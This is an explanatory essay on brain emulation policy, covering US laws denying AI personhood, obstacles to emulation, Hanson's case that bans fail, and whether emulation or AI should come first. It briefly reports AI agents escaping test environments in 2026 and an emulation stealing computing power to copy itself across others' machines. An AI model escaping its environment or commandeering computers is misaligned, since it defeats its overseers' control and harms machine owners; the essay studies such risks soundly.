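No country has settled the legal status of a running emulation. Some American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, which is the ability to hold rights and duties. Whether these laws cover emulations depends on their wording.

Idaho enacted the first of these laws in 2022. Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) reproduces the text: "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The law defines none of these terms. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was worried about an orangutan with rights, a brothel staffed by robots and lawsuits on behalf of nature. Her first draft denied personhood to all "animals", which arguably included people, and she had to introduce a corrected bill that also protected companies.

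The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is more careful but has the same gap. It forbids courts, legislators and other state bodies from granting personhood to eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, weather and any living thing that isn't human. It defines "land", and it defines "human being" as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, but it does not define artificial intelligence.

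A lawyer for an emulation in Utah could argue that its intelligence isn't artificial, since it copies a natural brain, and that software is not an object and belongs to no species. A court would probably reject this, because the emulation is a machine-made mind in the ordinary sense of the words and the legislature plainly wanted to reserve personhood for humans. Winning the argument would only leave a judge free to consider whether the emulation is a person.

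Tennessee's 2026 law leaves less room to argue that an emulation is a person. It excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2026). An emulation is a software program, so it is excluded whatever a court thinks of its mind. Legilist's *SB 837* (2026) shows that the original bill would also have defined "human being", "life" and "natural person", but the Senate cut those definitions. The remaining text is a rule for reading statutes and, unlike Utah's law, does not expressly forbid judges from recognising a new kind of person on other grounds.

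The same distinction explains why counts of these laws differ. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) lists four states with bans, including North Dakota. Liebman excludes North Dakota because its legislature removed the prohibition and passed only a general definition of "person". He seems right about the text, and on a strict reading Tennessee's law is closer to North Dakota's than to Utah's.

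The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, and it defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". That definition describes a brain emulation almost exactly. If the bill passed and someone later ran a faithful copy of a human brain in Ohio, the copy would be legally nonsentient.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws or bills expires or provides for a scientific review. It proposes a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. That seems a modest request, since the minds in question don't exist yet. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has also challenged Utah's version in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional,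 and the case was still pending in June 2026.

Experts mostly dislike the bans. Between February and April 2026, researchers interviewed 29 people about how society should govern AI systems that might be conscious. All 27 who discussed the state bills raised concerns. Some feared that a ban would harm AI systems that could suffer, or prevent useful contracts between humans and AI. Others said that legislatures shouldn't rule on a scientific question. But the interviewees generally agreed that today's AI systems should not have rights, and many thought the bills would have little effect. The researchers chose people already working on related questions, so the interviews are weak evidence of what lawyers or the public think.

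Supporters of the bans worry that a company might blame its software for an accident and escape liability. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose broad bans, accept that an AI system able to own property might gather wealth and power at people's expense. Copying makes this worse, since an emulation's owner could create new voters if each copy could vote. A state could deal with that by barring software from voting, without ruling out every other right.

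The bans would not stop anyone from making or running an emulation. They might even benefit its owner, who could copy, sell or delete it like any other program. Animal-welfare laws would not protect it, since they cover living animals. Liebman notes that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to avoid this situation and has called for a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI. No legislature has adopted one.

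An emulation might get some rights indirectly. Alexander and Caviola point out that the bans don't specify whether something that isn't a legal person can run a company, which is a legal person. An emulation in charge of a company could in effect sign contracts and hold property in the company's name.

### What is holding emulation back

A 2024 experiment suggests that law has little to do with the current pace of brain emulation. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, taking about ten hours to produce five minutes of brain activity. They had the computing power, and no rule stopped them, but they had no human connectome, so the simulation did not reproduce any real brain. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show a single cell. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, perhaps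 a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

Even a perfect connectome would leave the rules of learning unknown. Synapses strengthen and weaken over hours and days, but the methods that show them in full detail destroy the tissue, so scientists can observe each sample only once. Antidepressants, lost sleep and small genetic differences all affect memory or mood, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as a recognisable person and drift into someone else. Researchers could study the rules in neurons grown from reprogrammed adult cells, which would avoid the restrictions on embryos. A million measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million measurements might cost $5–10 billion, and nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs.

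The field also has few people and very little money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Schons thinks researchers could produce a good emulation of an insect or a larval fish within three to eight years for about $100 million. The largest American technology companies were projected to spend that much on AI roughly every 70 minutes in 2026. Schons expects a mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one to cost tens of billions by the late 2040s, though he says the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years.

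There is no sign so far that fear of regulation is keeping investors away from brain emulation, as it may have done with embryo editing. Schons mentions ethical concerns about human brain tissue only briefly, in a long list of technical and financial obstacles, and names no project that a law has stopped. A lack of data, knowledge and money is enough to explain why nobody has emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one.

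That could change if AI took over much of the work. AI could trace neurons and design experiments far faster than people do, but cultured neurons would still need one to three months to mature, and each block of brain tissue would still take several days to process. The 2026 estimate suggests that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to produce a human emulation. A three-month wait for a primate licence, which hardly matters in a twenty-year project, could be the slowest step in a one-year project.

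## Could regulation prevent or steer brain emulation?

Law has had little to do with the slow pace of brain emulation so far, but governments could pass much stricter rules if a human emulation became feasible. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that a ban would only delay emulation, because some country would develop it anyway. Whether he is right depends mostly on how fast that country could grow and on what other countries did in the meantime.

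### Hanson's argument

Hanson made an early version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which calls emulations "uploads". He expected calls for a ban on uploading, or on copying uploads, once "machine-people" began to compete with humans for wages. He wrote that without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would still develop uploads eventually. Even a world government might miss people who uploaded in secret and used cryptography to hide it.

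He later added economic growth to the argument. Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reproduces an exchange from about the time of his 2016 book, in which a Reddit user asked him how society would react to ems. He answered that most places would probably go slow, "with commissions, reports, small trials". A few places would leave ems alone, perhaps just out of neglect, and would quickly grow to dominate the world economy. This might lead to conflict, but he expected the places that allowed ems to win.

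The later version needs several premises:

- Ems can do most jobs more cheaply than people can, and they arrive before an AI that can do the same.
- At least one place permits them.
- That place has the skills and equipment to make and run them.
- Its economy then grows far faster than anyone else's.
- The rest of the world fails to stop it while it is still small.

Growth speeds up because firms can copy ems. A country can build machines quickly today, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. If a firm could copy a trained worker whenever it had a free computer, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could make computers. In 1994, Hanson gave the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. An investor would have reason to lend money for the hardware as long as another copy of her could earn more than it cost to run. The extra copies would push down lawyers'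 pay until it barely covered the cost of running a copy. Most uploads might refuse to be copied on such terms, but a few who agreed could fill the whole profession.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimated that an economy of brain emulations would double every few weeks. He based this on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on how much growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. Two past transitions are weak evidence of a trend, and the factory measure leaves out the roads, power stations and chip plants that factories depend on.

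### How quickly a small place could overtake the rest

Suppose that a permissive place starts with a share s of world output and doubles its output every d years, while the rest of the world doubles every D years. The place matches the rest of the world after t years, where

t = log₂((1 − s) / s) / (1/d − 1/D)

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as saying that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. A place with 0.1 percent of world output, roughly Luxembourg's share, would have to grow 999-fold relative to the rest of the world to match its output, which takes about ten doublings.

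| Doubling time | Starting from 0.1% of world output | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 1 year | 10.7 years | 7.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 5 years | 75 years | 50 years | 24 years |

Hanson's conclusion depends mainly on the premise about growth, because the doubling time matters far more than the starting share. A place that starts a hundred times larger would catch up only seven months sooner if its output doubles every month. Other governments have less than a year to respond if output doubles every month, and about a decade if it doubles every year. With a doubling time of five years, the place would need 75 years to catch up, even though it would grow about 15 percent a year, faster than China at its best.

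In the quoted passage, Hanson expects the transition to faster growth to take roughly a decade. Suppose that over ten years the permissive place's economy goes from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every month, and that its growth rate rises by the same proportion each year. It would match the rest of the world's output after about eight and a half years, but for the first six and a half it would still have less than 1 percent of world output. Other governments would have years of warning, though for most of that time the economic statistics would not look alarming.

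### Why the book assumes low regulation

*The Age of Em* describes a world with few rules on ems, but this is mostly an assumption rather than a forecast that regulation will fail. For each uncertain feature of his scenario, Hanson chose either the most likely value or a simple one that made further analysis easier, and he usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation. Economists have standard models of such markets, while a heavily regulated em economy could take countless forms. In the book's *Introduction*, he calls the scenario a "baseline" from which others can work out variations.

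Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the mass copying on which his scenario depends, but he thinks the strong surveillance it would require would be hard to manage. One of the last chapters of *The Age of Em* briefly considers stronger global governance and laws against copying as possible variations. The book's tiny wages and rapid economic doublings aren't evidence that governments will leave ems alone, because Hanson derived them from a world in which governments mostly do.

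The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that only about 2 percent of Hanson's book deals with biological humans during the age of em. They matter here because they would be the ones voting on a ban. Caplan also asked how Hanson expected readers to react to being told that ordinary humans would be "sidelined" and "earn zero wages". Voters might well react as those readers would.

### Would any country break ranks?

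Hanson himself supplied some of the best evidence against the premise that some country will always permit a technology. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 blog post, he asked why countries adopt such similar rules when any one of them might gain by doing the opposite. Many people had expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, for example, but it didn't. Governments everywhere had also rejected challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines, and most had copied the American approach to regulating aircraft.

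Hanson's explanation for this was that influential people in different countries talk to one another and settle on a shared opinion. He said regulators follow that opinion because they would be blamed far more for a failure if they had gone their own way. He also passed on the economist John Nye's suggestion that only a few countries can pursue a technology in its early years, so they write the first rules, and cautious regulators elsewhere adopt them later.

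Suppose each of the world's roughly 195 countries has a 95 percent chance of banning ems, and they all decide independently. The chance that every one of them bans ems is 0.95 to the power of 195, or about 1 in 22,000. If only ten countries can make an em, the chance that all ten ban them is 60 percent. If all countries follow a single consensus, the chance of a universal ban is 95 percent. Hanson's premise therefore seems almost certain if all 195 countries decide independently, but quite doubtful if they copy each other.

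Countries don't always copy each other's restrictions. Farmers in the Americas grew GM crops while Europe held back, and dozens of countries allowed the embryo research that Germany and Italy restricted. In those cases somebody had a product to sell or a promising experiment to run, whereas hardly anyone stood to gain from cloning a person. Brain emulations would be extremely valuable, which makes them look more like GM crops than human cloning. But unlike GM crops, they would also threaten almost everyone's wages at once.

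Hanson partly answers this in his post, observing that policy has varied much more over time than between countries because influential people sometimes change their minds together. A worldwide ban that rests on a shared opinion could therefore collapse everywhere within a few years. He also expects the values behind this kind of consensus to weaken in an age of em, though that could help undo a ban only once ems existed.

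He returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Why Excess Regulation?*, which doesn't mention ems. He argues that war rewarded states that could tax and conscript people on a large scale and ignore attempts to interfere. Those states then built national cultures to win support for their wars, and people who felt part of one community began using government to regulate each other's behaviour. He sees excess regulation as a side effect of this history. Firms adapt quickly because bad ones fail, but slow-moving governments control firms far more than the reverse.

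This explanation partly works against his older argument. If governments can keep harmful rules for generations without suffering for it, they could keep a ban on ems for a long time too. Hanson could answer that harmful rules last only because states have had few rivals strong enough to punish such mistakes, and that a neighbour whose economy doubled every month would be one. But then the ban would again fail only after somebody had broken it and prospered.

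### Could a permissive country build them?

A country that allows a technology may still be unable to develop it. New technologies mostly come from a few cities with skilled workers, investors, reliable courts and firms that can supply each other. These clusters are hard to build, and when regulation shuts one down, its work often stops instead of moving abroad. Countries that ignore international norms tend to be bad places for advanced research. The companies that hoped to edit embryos talked about working in Honduras and the United Arab Emirates, but nobody has announced the birth of a baby from an edited embryo in either country.

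Copying is much easier than inventing. Samuel Slater could set up Arkwright's machines in Rhode Island because Arkwright had already shown that they worked. The first scan of a human brain for emulation would be expensive and hard to hide, but a thief or a defector could take the finished map and undo a ban.

The country most likely to allow brain emulation while others restrict it may be a large one. China, for example, already has engineers with experience of brain-scale simulation. A country with 15 percent of world output would need two and a half doublings to match the rest of the world combined, which would take less than three years if its output doubled every year. Hanson's argument, which is weak for a small haven, is considerably stronger for a great power, but a great power is also much less likely to allow ems "just due to neglect".

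### Embargoes and force

The rest of the world could refuse to trade with the permissive place. Ten emulations that doubled in number every month would become 1,280 after seven months. At a rough estimate of 20,000 H100 chips each, that is more than all the world's AI chips could have run in April 2026. Cheaper hardware would allow more emulations, but the place would still have to buy its chips or make them. Its emulations couldn't keep doubling every month for long if it depended on suppliers whose output doubles every fifteen years. To avoid depending on them, it would need its own version of the whole chip industry, including machines that only one Dutch company makes today.

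American chip controls have leaked badly, so an embargo on a permissive place would probably leak too. But smugglers who can supply a few hundred thousand chips to a large economy can't supply a thousandfold increase in ten months. Even a leaky embargo might lengthen the doubling time from a month to a year, and the table shows how much difference that would make.

Outsiders could also attack. With output doubling every month, a place that began with 0.1 percent of world output would have 3 percent after five months and about 20 percent after eight. A coalition that acted in the first half-year would still be far richer than its target, but few alliances decide to go to war that fast.

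Hanson's prediction that the places allowing ems "will win" assumes that wealth soon turns into military power, and nuclear weapons make that much less certain. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet the North has far more than a twentieth of the South's political influence because it can threaten so much destruction. A small permissive state with nuclear weapons could deter an attack while it grew. Later, the slow-growing nuclear powers could deter the em state, even after it had become much richer than all of them.

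### What a ban would change if it only bought time

In 1994 Hanson also argued that delay would make the transition worse. Computers would keep improving while politicians held up uploading, so the first uploads would be cheap to copy and able to run very fast. The first few dozen people to upload might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. The change would also be more sudden, which he thought would make war more likely. He therefore wanted to speed up research on uploading.

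A ban on brain emulation that does not restrict computing could make the first emulation much cheaper to run when it arrives. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a ten-year ban would cut the cost of running it to a sixteenth. A limit on chips would not have this effect, because it would slow progress in computing too.

How the transition to brain emulations (ems) unfolds also depends on which technology arrives last. *The Age of Em* lists three that ems need: fast computers, brain scans and models of how each type of brain cell behaves. If computers come last, the transition is broad and people see it coming. If scans come last, people still see it coming, but it is narrow, presumably because a few projects would lead. If cell models come last, it is narrow and takes everyone by surprise. Hanson recommends speeding up work on cell models to make that surprise less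 likely. Researchers still know too little about how individual neurons respond to their inputs, so at present cell models may come last, which is the case he likes least. A ban on experiments with living brains would make that more likely.

His argument leaves out what people could do with the extra time. They could write laws on the status of ems, secure the computers that would run them, or acquire assets so that they depend less on wages, as Hanson advises. Delay is probably harmful on his assumptions if nobody uses the time, but good use of it by governments might change that.

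### When competition doesn't decide

Guive Assadi, writing at the Center for the Governance of AI, treats Hanson's scenario as one example of what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so over thousands of years farmers took nearly all the land. The same process could happen much faster among digital minds if their owners kept copying and altering whichever ones did their jobs best.

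Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this:

- A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage.
- Strong coordination between states could do the same without a central authority. He cites the campaign against the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey, that divided its waters into numbered spots, assigned them by lot and policed the system itself.
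- A strong advantage for defence would let a society ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who puts these at 70, 60 and 70 percent should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 29 percent or more, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first. To get the product below 5 percent with three equal probabilities, each has to be below 37 percent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular number. He wants to show that dismissing the possibility takes a good deal of confidence about politics in the far future.

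His standard is much stricter than the one a law on ems would need to meet. He points out that a world government could last for a million years and still leave most of the future to competition. A treaty that kept ems away for fifty years, or about two generations, would fail his test completely.

Assadi also explains why past restraint may be a poor guide to the future. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, apparently to their own disadvantage, yet they haven't been outcompeted. He suggests that rich societies can afford such choices, and that technology now changes the terms of competition before less competitive societies are eliminated. If growth slowed or living standards fell to subsistence, this protection would weaken. Hanson's ems would live close to subsistence, so a country full of them might struggle to maintain restrictions that put it at a disadvantage.

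Coordination on ems is difficult because a country could gain so much by cheating. Assadi reports the idea that countries signing a treaty could pay a large deposit in advance and lose it if they cheated. This could work for pollution, where the gain from cheating is modest, but a government that expected to double its output every month would gladly forfeit any deposit it could afford. Coordination looks more promising at the scanning stage, when a country has spent a great deal and gained nothing yet.

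### Emulations as treaty inspectors

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, agrees with much of Hanson's argument. He expects national rules on ems to impose large economic costs, so a country without such rules could quickly gain a decisive economic and military lead. Other countries might drop their rules to keep up, or the leading country might disarm them.

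Shulman thinks competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copied emulations whose members would readily let themselves be deleted for the sake of the group. A firm could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply productivity several times over. Superorganisms would also be frightening opponents, because they could replace their losses from backups. In one of Shulman's examples, a country could destroy its enemy but would lose 90 percent of its own population when the enemy retaliated. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might accept it.

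The same loyalty could help to enforce a treaty. Arms agreements often fail because neither side will let the other's inspectors into its secret sites. Shulman proposes joint teams of emulated inspectors, with copies from each signatory. The signatories would run them inside a shared open-source program that protected them from tampering. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, but only through short public messages, which would leave little room for smuggling out secrets. After each inspection the team would return to its saved state and forget everything else it had seen, so a government could admit foreign inspectors without revealing much. Shulman notes that this much monitoring could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

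In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values rarely hold large groups together. Cells in a body cooperate closely, members of a team or firm cooperate to some extent, and nations and species much less. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one em, the group also loses what the copies learn in different specialist jobs, because it may be impossible to merge their minds again. He thinks property rights and contracts would achieve most of the gains Shulman describes more cheaply.

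Hanson's reply weakens the idea that superorganisms would take over more than it weakens the proposal for inspectors, because a government needs to trust only its own copies on each team, and only for a few hours. The shared software is a bigger worry. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants hid cheats in honest-looking code for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program accepted objects with very little fissile material as real warheads, which would have let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Two hostile governments would have to rule out such tricks in a far more complicated program. The inspectors would also have to be ems, so they could help police an em world but couldn't prevent the first em.

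### Ways to steer emulation

Even if a permanent ban is unlikely, governments might still influence how emulation arrives. They could try to prevent digital minds for a time, protect the ones that exist, or integrate them into society. Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium on sentient AI is an example of the first approach.

Anders Sandberg, who has studied brain emulation for many years, focused on protecting emulations in a 2014 paper on the ethics of the subject. He proposed that researchers should assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, so they shouldn't perform an experiment on an emulated mouse if it would be too cruel to perform on a real one. Researchers could also block an emulated animal's pain without the side effects of a real drug. He warned that failed early human emulations might be confused or in distress, but a laboratory could pause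 a damaged emulation and store it until someone knew how to repair it.

In another paper, Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley asked whether emulation would be dangerous, and discussed computer security at length. They argued that if people can reliably protect their own computers, emulation is comparatively safe, and safer still if developed openly. If attackers can always break in, an em that steals computing power can multiply on other people's machines, and publishing the software could make matters worse. They tentatively favoured open research. The escape of AI agents from their test environments in 2026 suggests that the possibility of persistently insecure computers deserves more weight than it might have seemed to then.

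Hanson's 1994 essay makes the fullest case for integrating uploads. He compares them to short people, who could in theory band together and kill everyone taller, but don't because they live among tall people and would have to wonder which group came next. He would let uploads work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and he warns against treating them as property or banishing them to space. If voters insisted on action, he would tax uploads and their copies and pay the proceeds to people who had lost their wages. He admits that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich, if each copy is counted separately.

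If competition between countries defeats bans, as Hanson argues, it also defeats the tax, along with minimum wages and limits on working hours, only more slowly. Suppose two economies start at the same size and grow according to how much they reinvest. One doubles every month. The other taxes away a fifth of what it would have reinvested, so it doubles about every five weeks. After a year, the untaxed economy is five times as large as the taxed one. If the untaxed economy doubled every year instead, the same tax would leave it only 15 percent larger after a year, a gap governments could probably accept.

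Rules that cost little, or that benefit an em's owner, should survive competition best. Owners already have reason to guard against theft, since a thief can turn one stolen copy into a million unpaid rivals. Blocking pain in an emulated mouse costs almost nothing, but a right to leisure would be much harder to keep. Adopting rules before the first human is emulated could also help. If Nye is right that the first few countries set the standards for everyone else, early rules in those countries could spread widely, even without a treaty.

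### AI first or emulation first?

If regulators capped the training of AI models but left brain emulation unrestricted, investors would have a reason to consider emulation instead. For now the effect would be small. Even optimistic estimates put the first human emulation in the late 2040s, so the limits on AI would have to last about twenty years for emulation to arrive first. Those limits could also slow emulation, because researchers rely on AI to trace neurons.

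*The Age of Em* assumes that brain emulations, or ems, will arrive before human-level AI. Hanson expected AI research to be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. That now looks like one of his weakest assumptions, since AI attracts far more people and money than brain emulation does.

In Hanson's scenario, the place that permits ems grows because it has cheap workers that nobody else has. But if AI can do most jobs before ems arrive, and every country has cheap AI workers, a country that bans ems gives up very little. A ban on ems could then last for a long time, and the argument about one permissive country would apply to AI instead.

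People who expect both brain emulation and advanced AI disagree about which would be safer to have first. Ems would start with human values and ways of thinking, which would make them easier to understand than an artificial mind. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described emulation as an unstable stopping point that might still help people build safe AI. Fast, trusted ems could do years of safety research in a few months.

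Ems could also do years of ordinary AI research in a few months. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that work on emulation might first produce AI that uses some of the brain's methods without copying a whole mind. He thought this could be more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed without copying the brain. He also argued that if emulation comes first, humanity has to survive two transitions, first to ems and then to advanced AI, whereas a safe and very capable AI that came first could help manage the arrival of ems.

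The trade-off can be put in one line. Let a be the chance of disaster if AI comes first, e the chance of disaster when ems arrive first, and b the chance that AI still causes a disaster later, with ems around to help. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − e) · (1 − b) > 1 − a

If a is 20 percent and e is 10 percent, then b has to be below about 11 percent, so ems would have to cut the danger from AI almost in half to break even. Salamon's hope that ems could help build safe AI is a reason to expect a low b. Shulman gives a reason to expect a higher b. Competition between ems could reward firms that recklessly altered ems' minds, and the ems handling the arrival of AI might no longer think much like the people they were copied from. Caplan thinks ems would not be very typical of humans even at the start, because employers would choose to copy the most robot-like people.
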